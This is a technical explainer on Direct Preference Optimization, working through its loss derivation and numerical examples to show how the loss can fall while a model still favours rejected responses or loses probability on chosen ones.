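# Preference optimisation that lowers its loss while the model still favours rejected responses

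## Preference fine-tuning and two ways it goes wrong

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes large language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge preferred. Training adjusts the model to increase the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and many variants have followed.

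DPO's loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. It can also fall while the preferred response becomes less probable than it was before training. Either failure can occur without the other. Both result from what the loss measures and what it leaves out, as a short derivation will show after some definitions.

### Responses, probabilities and preference pairs

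A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, with x for the prompt and y for the response:

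π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The policy, π, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning.

The product of a hundred token probabilities is tiny, so practitioners use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a log-probability of about −120. If each token has a probability of one third instead, the total is about −110. That small difference per token makes the second response more than 20,000 times as probable as the first. Each additional token also adds a negative term, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities whatever their quality.

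A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person may judge which response is better, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most popular datasets now use a strong model to rate other models' outputs. Some developers instead take the chosen responses from a stronger model and the rejected ones from a weaker model. For the open model Olmo 3, these were Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters respectively. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

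The label on a pair records only which response is better, not how probable either response is under the policy trained on it. That policy may not have generated either response.

### Rewards and the KL penalty

Learning from such pairs requires a link between a numerical score and a choice. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the judge prefers the response y_c to the response y_r with probability

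P(y_c over y_r) = exp r(x, y_c) / [exp r(x, y_c) + exp r(x, y_r)] = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model, a network that outputs a score, by minimising −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) over the preference pairs. They then let the policy generate responses, score these with the reward model, and update the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The objective for this second stage is to maximise

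average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the policy, with trainable parameters θ, and π_ref is the frozen reference policy, usually the checkpoint from which this stage of training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that are improbable under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

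Without that penalty, a policy can drift towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and stops it from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and DPO rests on it. Among all possible distributions over responses, the best one is

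π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The probability of each response under π_opt is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. π_opt maximises the objective because, for a given prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π_opt. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

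As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce. But it can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. The two responses of a pair share their prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the probability of the judge's choice, written entirely in terms of two language models. The last step puts the trainable policy π_θ in the place of the unknown optimum and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair, this gives the DPO loss:

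loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

Training minimises the average loss over the dataset. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of a response, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. These implicit rewards replace the separate reward model.

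DPO saves considerable computation because the policy generates nothing during training and each pair requires only four log-probabilities. Two of these come from the frozen reference policy and can be computed once in advance. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning performs slightly better, but that developers of leading models still use DPO and related methods extensively because these methods are so simple. *WildTrace* (2026) lists DPO, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of a modern training recipe.

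Recent practice supports this, with exceptions. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Thomson Reuters built from open-weight Qwen models for legal and tax work, using two rounds of DPO to prepare them for reinforcement learning. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), DPO is the last of three post-training stages. OpenAI offers DPO as a service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. By contrast, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the policy learns from its own outputs rather than from a fixed set of pairs.

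### Three margins and two accuracies

The loss becomes easier to read when the terms are regrouped by model instead of by response. The absolute margin is the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus its log-probability of the rejected one:

δ_θ = log π_θ(y_c | x) − log π_θ(y_r | x)

The reference margin, δ_ref, is the same difference under the reference policy. The relative margin is δ_θ − δ_ref. With these, as in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the loss for a pair shrinks to

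loss = −log σ( β (δ_θ − δ_ref) )

The loss combines four log-probabilities into a single number, the relative margin, which discards two pieces of information. Subtracting the rejected response's log-probability from the chosen one's removes their common level, so if both fall by 50, the loss does not change. Subtracting the reference margin removes the information about which response the policy finds more probable. A relative margin of zero means only that the policy and the reference policy have the same margin between the two responses, which may favour either one.

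Each kind of margin has its own measure of success. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs whose relative margin is positive, and ranking accuracy is the share whose absolute margin is positive, meaning that the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) argue that ranking accuracy matters more in practice because a deployed model samples its text from π_θ, not from the ratio of π_θ to π_ref.

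Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality, however. One complication is that chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their log-probabilities and can be enough to rank them below the rejected ones. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length removes this effect, but it is unclear how to sample text from the resulting scores, so the corrected ranking may not mean much in practice either. The paper reports ranking accuracy with and without this correction.

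### One pair, three outcomes

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy assigns log-probabilities of −120 to the chosen response and −110 to the rejected one, as with the two 100-token responses above. The reference margin is then −10. A pair is pessimistic when the reference policy gives the rejected response the higher probability, as it does here. The policy starts training identical to the reference policy, so the relative margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The table shows this starting point and three possible outcomes of training for the pair.

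| Chosen, rejected | Absolute margin | Relative margin | Loss | Has the chosen response lost probability? | Is the rejected response still ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −120, −110 (start) | −10 | 0 | 0.69 | – | yes |
| −125, −121 | −4 | 6 | 0.44 | yes | yes |
| −118, −114 | −4 | 6 | 0.44 | no | yes |
| −125, −140 | 15 | 25 | 0.08 | yes | no |

Both problems occur at (−125, −121). The chosen response has lost 5 units of log-probability, which makes it about 150 times less probable than before. The rejected response has lost 11, so the relative margin is 6. Multiplying by β gives 0.6, and the loss, −log σ(0.6), is about 0.44. The loss has fallen, but the policy still gives the rejected response about 55 times the probability of the chosen one.

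At (−118, −114) the chosen response has gained 2 units and the rejected one has lost 4, so the relative margin is again 6 and the loss 0.44. The only fault here is that the model still favours the rejected response, but the loss is the same as for the pair whose chosen response collapsed. The two accuracies are also the same, because both pairs have a positive relative margin and a negative absolute margin. The implicit reward of the chosen response does differ, at −0.5 for (−125, −121) and +0.2 for (−118, −114).

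The outcome (−125, −140) has by far the lowest loss and counts as a success under both accuracies. The chosen response is now more than three million times as probable as the rejected one, but it has lost exactly as much probability as it did at (−125, −121). A policy's probabilities over all possible responses add up to one, so the probability these two lost has gone to other responses, about which the pair contains no judgement.

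Yang and colleagues use the term "pathological convergence" for a policy that lowers its DPO loss while it continues to favour the rejected responses. They define an "undesirable region" for pairs whose absolute margin has improved on the reference margin but is still below zero, as at (−118, −114). The table cannot show convergence, because each row records a pair at a single moment, and a pair with an absolute margin of −4 might be stuck there or might be on its way to a positive value.

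A drop in the chosen response's probability during training has several names. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it "likelihood displacement", which they define as a drop in the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen responses even though training has reduced the loss. They also apply the term to single pairs. Lambert calls it "preference displacement". *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for a more extreme version, in which the probabilities of both responses approach zero. Razin and colleagues' definition is more useful here because it does not depend on what happens to the rejected response.

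Razin and colleagues also state that the two failures are related but distinct. They note that when displacement occurs, the chosen response often remains more probable than the rejected one, as it did in their experiments. The pair at (−125, −140) is an example. Fixing one failure therefore doesn't necessarily fix the other. Moving the pair from (−125, −121) to (−118, −114) restores the chosen response's probability but still leaves it less probable than the rejected one. If the pair then moves to (−125, −140), the order is corrected, but the chosen response becomes about a thousand times less probable.

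## How the loss falls while the rejected response stays ahead

In the example above, the rejected response starts 10 units of log-probability ahead. By the time training has closed that gap, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313, so more than half of the initial loss disappears while the policy still favours the rejected response. The share is larger for pairs where the reference policy favours the rejected response by a wider margin.

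### The loss at which the order flips

Chen and colleagues state the relationship as a theorem. Let the reference margin be −c, so that a positive c measures how far the reference policy favours the rejected response. The policy then ranks the pair correctly if and only if the pair's loss is at or below

−log σ(βc)

The proof takes one line. With δ_ref = −c the loss is −log σ(β(δ_θ + c)), which falls steadily as δ_θ rises and equals −log σ(βc) at δ_θ = 0, where the two responses are equally probable. (Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct.)

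The table gives this threshold for β = 0.1. Its last column shows how strongly the pair still affects the policy just before the order flips, on a scale from 0 to 1 defined by the gradient formula below.

| Error of the reference policy, c | Loss at which the order flips | Share of the starting loss gone by then | Gradient weight left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 32% | 0.378 |
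| 20 | 0.127 | 82% | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 99% | 0.0067 |

An error of 20 makes the rejected response almost 500 million times as probable as the chosen one. Over two responses of 200 tokens each, this amounts to 0.1 per token, which means the reference policy assigns each token of the chosen response about 10% less probability on average. Differences in length can produce much larger gaps. Yang and colleagues measured reference margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and found a standard deviation of about 47. Errors of 50 are therefore not unusual, and for such a pair DPO can remove 99% of the loss without correcting the order.

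So a loss value does not show which response the model favours unless the reference margin is also known. In the earlier example, the chosen response was still behind by 4 at a loss of 0.44. If the reference policy had favoured the rejected response by only 5, the chosen response would have been ahead by 1 at the same loss. A loss below 0.693 means that the margin has grown from its reference value, so it guarantees that the chosen response is ahead only if the reference policy did not favour the rejected one.

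The average loss over a dataset can also fall without any pair changing order. Suppose the reference policy ranks one pair correctly and another incorrectly. If training raises the relative margin of the first pair to 25 and leaves the second unchanged, the average loss drops from 0.69 to 0.39, but the model still favours the rejected response in the second pair.

The theorem is an identity between two descriptions of the same margin, so it cannot by itself show that the threshold is hard to reach. Chen and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from it, that even mild errors in the reference policy can make it "virtually impossible" for DPO to correct the ranking. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the theory as independent of how the optimisation proceeds, because whether a low loss is hard to reach depends on the gradient.

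### The gradient weakens before the order is right

For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the policy's parameters is

−β × w × [∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x)], with w = σ(−β(δ_θ − δ_ref))

The bracket is the direction in parameter space that widens the margin in favour of the chosen response. The gradient weight w scales the step and is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the judge would have picked the rejected response. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so w is 1/2 for every pair. It falls as the relative margin grows. When the order is about to flip, the relative margin equals c, so w is σ(−βc), shown in the last column of the table. The loss equals −log(1 − w), which is close to w when w is small, so 0.0067 appears twice in the bottom row.

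Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this problem "premature satisfaction". On a pessimistic pair, the weight shrinks once the policy improves on the reference policy, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Their example has β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a current margin of −1. The relative margin is 2, so the weight is σ(−2), or 0.119. This is less than a quarter of the starting weight, although the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one. A logistic loss on the absolute margin would give the same pair a weight of σ(1), or 0.73.

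Yuan and colleagues also show that w is at most exp(−β(δ_θ − δ_ref)) once the relative margin is positive, and they describe the gradient as shrinking exponentially from that point. That description is too strong for small margins, because the bound approximates w well only when the relative margin is several times 1/β. Training starts at a relative margin of zero, and w does not change abruptly there.

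The choice of β = 1 also makes the effect in the example look larger. Yuan and colleagues chose β from 0.01 and 0.1 for standard losses in their own experiments. At β = 0.1, the same two margins give a weight of 0.45, barely below the starting value, and the relative margin has to reach 20 before the weight falls to 0.119. Premature satisfaction is therefore a serious problem for pairs on which the reference policy's error is well above 1/β, and a minor one for the rest.

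A smaller β lets pairs flip at a higher loss. A pair with an error of 50 flips at a loss of 0.474 when β = 0.01, compared with 0.0067 when β = 0.1. But a smaller β also weakens the constraint keeping the policy close to the reference policy on every pair, including those that need no correction.

### Region U

A pair in this stretch of training is in the undesirable region of Yang and colleagues, or U for short:

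δ_ref < δ_θ < 0

Only pessimistic pairs can enter U. A pair that DPO corrects gradually must pass through U, so a pair that is in U halfway through training does not by itself indicate a problem.

The first part of Yang and colleagues' proposition about U is that the region is not empty. They state this for pairs so badly misordered that even the optimal RLHF policy would favour the rejected response, but their proof requires only that the reference margin δ_ref be negative, since there are then values between it and zero. The second part concerns the gradient, whose weight is below 1/2 inside U because the relative margin is positive there. The weight shrinks as the absolute margin rises towards zero, and they infer that policies have difficulty escaping U.

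Unfortunately, a pair's weight is largest at the beginning, when the policy has made no progress on it, and shrinks as the policy gets closer to ranking the pair correctly. The weight keeps falling smoothly after the order flips, and nothing in the DPO loss marks the edge of U, where the flip happens.

### A ranking loss with a negative target

Yang and colleagues offer a second picture, borrowed from the methods that search engines use to order their results. Such systems often train a scoring function with a margin ranking loss, also known as a hinge loss:

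max(0, m − (s_c − s_r))

Here s_c and s_r are the scores of the better and the worse item, and m is the target margin. The loss is zero once s_c exceeds s_r by at least m. Designers set m at zero or above so that zero loss means the better item scores at least as high as the worse one.

The DPO loss is a smoothed version of this loss, with log-probabilities as the scores and the reference margin as the target. If z is the relative margin, the DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−βz)). The proof uses the limit of the DPO loss divided by β as β becomes very large.

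- If z is positive, the exponential vanishes and so does the loss.
- If z is negative, the loss is −βz plus a vanishing term, and dividing by β leaves −z.
- If z is zero, the result is (log 2)/β, which also vanishes.

The limit is max(0, δ_ref − δ_θ), a hinge loss with m = δ_ref.

For the pair at (−120, −110), the target is −10, so the hinge loss is zero whenever the rejected response leads by 10 or less. This is already true before training begins. No one designing a ranking system would choose such a target, but DPO uses it because it takes each pair's target from the reference policy, regardless of its sign.

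The hinge approximation has a limitation that Yang and colleagues do not discuss at length. Training starts with a relative margin of zero on every pair, which is the corner of the hinge, and the exact hinge loss has no slope beyond that corner. It would therefore not push the policy to improve on the reference policy. DPO does improve on the reference because at any practical β the corner is rounded, and the rounded part extends over several multiples of 1/β. With β = 0.1, 1/β is 10 units of log-probability. The hinge is a poor description for a pair with an error of 5, which can be corrected well inside the rounded part, but a fair one for a pair with an error of 50, which has to move far out to where the curve is nearly flat.

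### Slow progress or convergence

For a single pair, the DPO loss has no point where training would settle with the rejected response ahead, however long it ran. Taken literally, Yang and colleagues' term "pathological convergence" and their remark that policies can "become trapped" imply that such a point exists.

At the start of training, the gradient weight is 1/2 however negative the reference margin is. Their claim that a very negative reference margin makes the gradient small holds only for pairs compared at the same absolute margin δ_θ. At δ_θ = −4 and β = 0.1, a pair whose reference margin was −10 has a weight of 0.35, and a pair whose reference margin was −50 has a weight of 0.01. But the second pair's margin has risen by 46 to reach that point, while the first's has risen by 6.

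As the absolute margin approaches zero, the weight for any fixed pair tends to σ(−βc), which may be tiny but is positive. The proof by Yang and colleagues instead has the weight tending to zero. The loss falls as the margin rises, both inside and outside U. Yang and colleagues note in an appendix that the loss always pushes the margin upward.

How much the shrinking weight slows a pair down is a matter of calculation. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, analyse DPO with a simplified model in which training adjusts coefficients on fixed features of the responses. They use it to study which rejected responses make good training data, but it also serves here. In their model every pair starts with the same weight of 1/2, and its push on the coefficients decays as its margin grows. For a pair trained alone, with small steps, let s be β times the relative margin.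 Then s grows at a rate proportional to the weight, 1/(1 + eˢ). Integrating from s = 0 to s = βc gives the training time needed to flip the order:

time ∝ βc + exp(βc) − 1

If the weight had stayed at 1/2, the time would have been 2βc in the same units. The comparison for β = 0.1 is as follows.

| Error of the reference policy, c | Time to flip with DPO's weight | Time to flip with a constant weight of 1/2 | Ratio |
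|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 152 | 10 | 15 |

Every time in the table is finite, so every pair would eventually flip. But the time needed to correct an error grows much faster than the error itself. An error of 50 is 10 times as large as an error of 5 but takes more than 130 times as long to correct. A run long enough to flip all the mildly misordered pairs may leave the badly misordered ones almost as far behind as they were, and developers do not run DPO for long. Yuan and colleagues, for example, trained all their models for a single epoch, or one pass through the data.

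Real convergence to the wrong order is possible with a different loss. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the logistic function with a square:

IPO loss = (δ_θ − δ_ref − 1/(2τ))²

The constant τ has a role similar to that of β. The IPO loss reaches zero when the absolute margin equals δ_ref + 1/(2τ), and it rises again if the margin goes further. Chen and colleagues point out that if the reference margin is below −1/(2τ), a policy with zero IPO loss necessarily ranks the pair wrongly. With τ = 0.1, the pair at (−120, −110) has a target margin of −5. A policy that reaches this target still makes the rejected response about 150 times as probable as the chosen one. Training on that pair has then converged, so continuing it changes nothing, whereas DPO on a single pair does not converge.

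With many pairs, all of them share the policy's parameters, so their gradients can cancel, and contradictory labels can hold a margin at a finite value. A pair with little weight also has little effect on its own margin. When a pair with an error of 50 is about to flip, its weight is about a seventy-fifth of what it was at the start, so the other pairs in the batch largely determine whether it moves forward or back. This can stall a pair inside U permanently, but the stall then comes from the rest of the data as much as from the pair's own loss.

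Yang and colleagues tracked the share of pairs in U during training. They first deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the remainder. The share starts at zero because the policy and the reference policy are initially identical. It rises once the margins of pessimistic pairs begin to improve, and declines later as some of those margins cross zero. According to Yang and colleagues, many others get stuck just below zero. The share of pairs in U cannot establish this, because it counts stalled and slow pairs together.

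Yuan and colleagues tracked a more informative measure for a Llama-3-8B model, the average absolute margin over pessimistic pairs in held-out data. They report that a DPO variant with a clipped reference margin raised this average faster and further than DPO did. This result is consistent with DPO making slow progress on these pairs, and it does not imply that its progress stopped.

### How few pairs flip in practice

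The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements on chatbot replies. They trained each model three times with different random seeds. In each run, they made five passes through the data for GPT-2 and Pythia, but only one for Llama 2 because of the compute required.

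To see what happened to individual pairs, they drew 1,000 at random from the training set and sorted them into four groups, according to whether the reference policy and the current policy each ranked the pair correctly. They then looked at the point where the loss on held-out data was lowest. A careful developer would stop training there, because the model overfits beyond that point.

In most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs, the lowest validation loss came at the end of the first epoch. For Pythia-2.8B, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had flipped by then. The training loss had been falling mostly because the margins widened on pairs that the reference policy had already ranked correctly.

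Chen and colleagues add that ranking accuracy improved substantially, but only far into the overfitting phase. With the same loss and the same pairs, more training steps flipped more pairs to the correct order, which would not have happened if the policy had already converged to the wrong one. These later flips have limited practical use, though, because they occur on training pairs while the model is getting worse on held-out ones.

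A plot of the same 1,000 pairs at the best checkpoint shows each pair's loss against its reference margin. The threshold curve −log σ(βc) perfectly separates the correctly ranked pairs from the others, as the theorem guarantees. The experiment adds that the pairs the trained policy ranks correctly tend to be those the reference policy ranked correctly, and that few pessimistic pairs fall below the curve.

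The result held across the three models and their seeds, but it comes from one dataset, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 10% figure could mean that the weights shrank too early or that one epoch did not move the margins very far. By the calculation above, the shrinking weight adds only 15% to the time needed to correct an error of 5 at β = 0.1. If many of the unflipped pairs had errors of that size, the early shrinkage explains little of their failure to flip.

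Some of the pairs that Chen and colleagues print in full point to a third cause. On three of the hardest, the reference policy favoured the rejected response by 458, 423 and 419 units. At the best checkpoint, the losses on these pairs, averaged over three seeds, were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, all above the starting value of 0.693. A loss above that value means a negative relative margin, so training had typically left the policy favouring the rejected response more strongly than the reference policy did. These pairs had not entered U, and their weights had grown (a loss of 3.05 corresponds to a weight of about 0.95), so premature satisfaction cannot explain their high losses.

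Length may explain why some pairs remain misranked. In the hardest pair, a user says that they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." If training on the other pairs lowers the log-probability of every token by as little as 0.1, the total log-probability falls by 20 for a 200-token response and by 0.4 for a four-token response. The relative margin then drops by almost 20, regardless of the pair's own gradient. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they observed that the hard pairs are substantially longer than the easy ones.

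Even a pair that starts nearly level can move the wrong way during training. Chen and colleagues also list three pairs that should be easy to flip, with errors of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.45. Two of them ended with losses of 0.19 and 0.16, low enough for a correct order at any β up to 1. The third ended at 0.86, so it moved the wrong way. In that pair, a user wants suggestions for heavy things to put inside a piano. The chosen response proposes calling it "a dumpster fire piano", while the rejected one offers to help and warns about damage. Many readers would have preferred the rejected response, and if most labels in the dataset favour replies like it, training on the other pairs will have pulled the policy away from this label.

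## What the loss aims at when it is fully minimised

Slow training explains only some of the pairs that stay in the wrong order. For others, a policy that perfectly minimised the DPO loss would still favour the rejected response. Which pairs these are depends on how consistently judges label them and on whether the policy can represent the rewards behind the labels.

### When judges disagree

Suppose many judges compare the same two responses and 73% prefer one, called the chosen response here. The dataset contains the pair many times, with the labels reversed in 27% of the records. Let p be the majority's share and let the reward gap Δr be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = σ(Δr), so a 73% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.

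Write z for β(δ_θ − δ_ref), the relative margin multiplied by β. The average DPO loss over all records of the pair is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z)

As z grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where σ(z) = p, which means z = Δr. The absolute margin at the minimum, δ*, is therefore

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

RLHF with the same rewards has the same optimum, because its best policy, derived earlier, also shifts the reference margin by exactly Δr/β. Chen and colleagues prove this as a theorem and express it through the judges' votes:

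π*(y_c | x) / π*(y_r | x) = [π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a dataset that records the true proportions of votes. It also assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response.

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 adds 10 to the margin, so a reference margin of −15 gives an optimum of −5. Training reduces the rejected response from about 3.3 million times as likely as the chosen one to about 150 times as likely. At the optimum, the 73% of records with the majority's label each push the margin up with a gradient weight of 0.27, and the 27% with the minority's label each push it down with a weight of 0.73, so the pushes cancel. The average loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.582, the lowest any policy can reach, and the policy has converged inside region U.

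The right answer under the RLHF objective is also −5. The table shows this for a case where the two responses are the only possible ones and have rewards of 1 and 0.

| Absolute margin | Probability of the chosen response | Mean reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 (reference) | 0.00003% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.0067 | 0.0060 | 0.0007 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
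| 5 | 99.3% | 0.99 | 1.49 | −0.49 |

Making the two responses equally probable would add 0.5 to the reward but 0.68 to the penalty. The penalty in effect makes the reference policy's odds count as evidence, and a 73% majority is too weak to outweigh odds of three million to one.

More generally, the optimum favours the chosen response only if Δr is greater than βc, where c is the reference policy's error. At β = 0.1, the majority must exceed 62% for an error of 5, 82% for an error of 15 and 99.3% for an error of 50. A developer who finds this too cautious can lower β. Halving it to 0.05 doubles the shift in the example to 20 and moves the optimum from −5 to 5.

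### When the labels never vary

According to Chen and colleagues, the great majority of datasets either rely on a single judge or publish only the aggregate choice, so they do not record how judges split. If every record of a pair has the same label, the second term of the average loss disappears. This leaves the single-label loss of the previous section, which has no minimum at any finite margin.

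Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, pointed out in 2023 that a preference that holds with certainty implies an infinite reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability, however large β is. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, extend this argument to whole datasets. If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response, driving the loss to its lower limit makes every relative margin infinite. Changing β can affect how fast the policy approaches this end point, but not where it ends up.

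Nor can the reference policy. With labels that never vary, a policy that still favours the rejected response has simply not finished training.

In the setting of Fisch and colleagues, a policy is optimal if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response any probability above zero. A policy could therefore lower a chosen response's probability to one in a billion, put almost all the remaining probability on text that appears nowhere in the dataset, and still minimise the loss.

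Labels in real training fall somewhere between varied and one-sided. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a single rater's choice with a unanimous preference, because one vote is a poor estimate of the majority's size. If judges split 73 to 27 and only one of them labels the pair, there is a 27% chance that the label reflects the minority's preference. In that case, minimising the loss on that label makes an unrestricted policy favour the response most judges rejected, by a margin that grows without limit.

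Because pairs share the policy's parameters, though, similar pairs with opposite labels can act as repeated votes on the same question. A policy may be close to the finite optimum while it has learned only what the pairs have in common, but it moves toward the infinite one once it starts to memorise individual labels. This is consistent with the flips that Chen and colleagues saw deep in the overfitting phase. Judge models complicate this, because a judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair produces no disagreement when asked again, even if the two responses are nearly equal in quality.

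### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under a condition that earlier work overlooked. Their theorem states that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if

δ_ref > −Δr/β for every pair in the dataset

This amounts to requiring that RLHF's optimal policy give every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues' theorem does not require this. In the example above, the condition fails because −15 is less than −10, but both methods still have their optimum at −5.

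The two theorems disagree because they assume different labels. In their main text, Yang and colleagues say that DPO's derivation is valid only when the RLHF optimum favours the chosen response. They correct this in their appendix, where they write that the algebra holds whatever the sign of δ* and that the condition concerns only whether the two objectives are equivalent. They argue there that the DPO loss always pushes the margin upward, so the optimal margin is infinite under DPO but finite under RLHF. This is true with one-sided labels, but it is equally true of pairs that satisfy the condition.

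The proof uses one kind of label to show that the condition is sufficient and the other to show that it is necessary. For sufficiency, the labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, which makes the RLHF optimum a stationary point of the DPO loss, even when that optimum is negative. For necessity, the proof takes a pair that violates the condition and raises its margin slightly above the RLHF optimum, which lowers the loss. This calculation includes only records with the majority's label and does not depend on the sign of the optimum.

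For the pair with an optimum of −5, raising the margin to −3 lowers the loss on the majority's label from 0.313 to 0.263 but raises the loss averaged over both labels from 0.582 to 0.586. The table compares the optima for a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, where RLHF uses the true rewards.

| Labels | Reference margin | DPO's optimum | RLHF's optimum | Same optimum? | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
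| Split 73 to 27 | 15 | 25 | 25 | yes | yes |
| Split 73 to 27 | −15 | −5 | −5 | yes | no |
| Always the same | 15 | infinite | 25 | no | yes |
| Always the same | −15 | infinite | −5 | no | no |

In all four rows, whether the methods agree depends on the labels and not on the reference margin. Yang and colleagues use both versions of DPO's optimum. In their appendix, they use the finite optimum, δ_ref + Δr/β, when they compare DPO with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization.

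The one-sided rows also give the two methods different information, since RLHF has the true rewards and DPO has only the labels. A reward model trained on labels that never vary has the same kind of loss as DPO, so in theory its score gaps would also grow without limit, making RLHF's optimum infinite. In practice, developers can regularise a reward model to keep its score gaps moderate, and Fisch and colleagues use this in their own remedy.

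The inequality correctly describes when the shared optimum favours the chosen response. Where the inequality does not hold and labels vary, the optimum lies at or below zero, usually inside U. Yang and colleagues accept this outcome for RLHF as the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The same defence applies to DPO because it reaches the same policy. Anyone who wants the chosen response to come first in every case has to change the objective, as Constrained Preference Optimization does.

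### Should the chosen wording come first?

A good policy might not rank every chosen response first, because a preference pair compares two exact texts, while judges mostly care about what the texts say. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, stress that almost any message has near-equivalents. In their example, people guess someone's favourite pet, and "cat" and "feline" are the same guess. If people are evenly divided between dogs and cats, adding "feline" to the options shouldn't make "dog" less popular, but a Bradley-Terry model extended to three options cuts the share for "dog" from a half to a third.

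Xu and colleagues use this to criticise models of choice, but it also applies to rankings. Suppose a policy gives a good answer 90% of the time, split equally among 100 wordings, and a bad answer 5% of the time, always in the same wording. Each good wording then has a probability of 0.9%. Pairing one of them with the bad answer gives an absolute margin of −1.7, even though the policy gives the good answer 18 times as often as the bad one.

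The effect of length, described earlier, works in the same direction. A policy might have to nearly memorise the exact wording of a long, detailed answer to rank that answer above a one-line reply.

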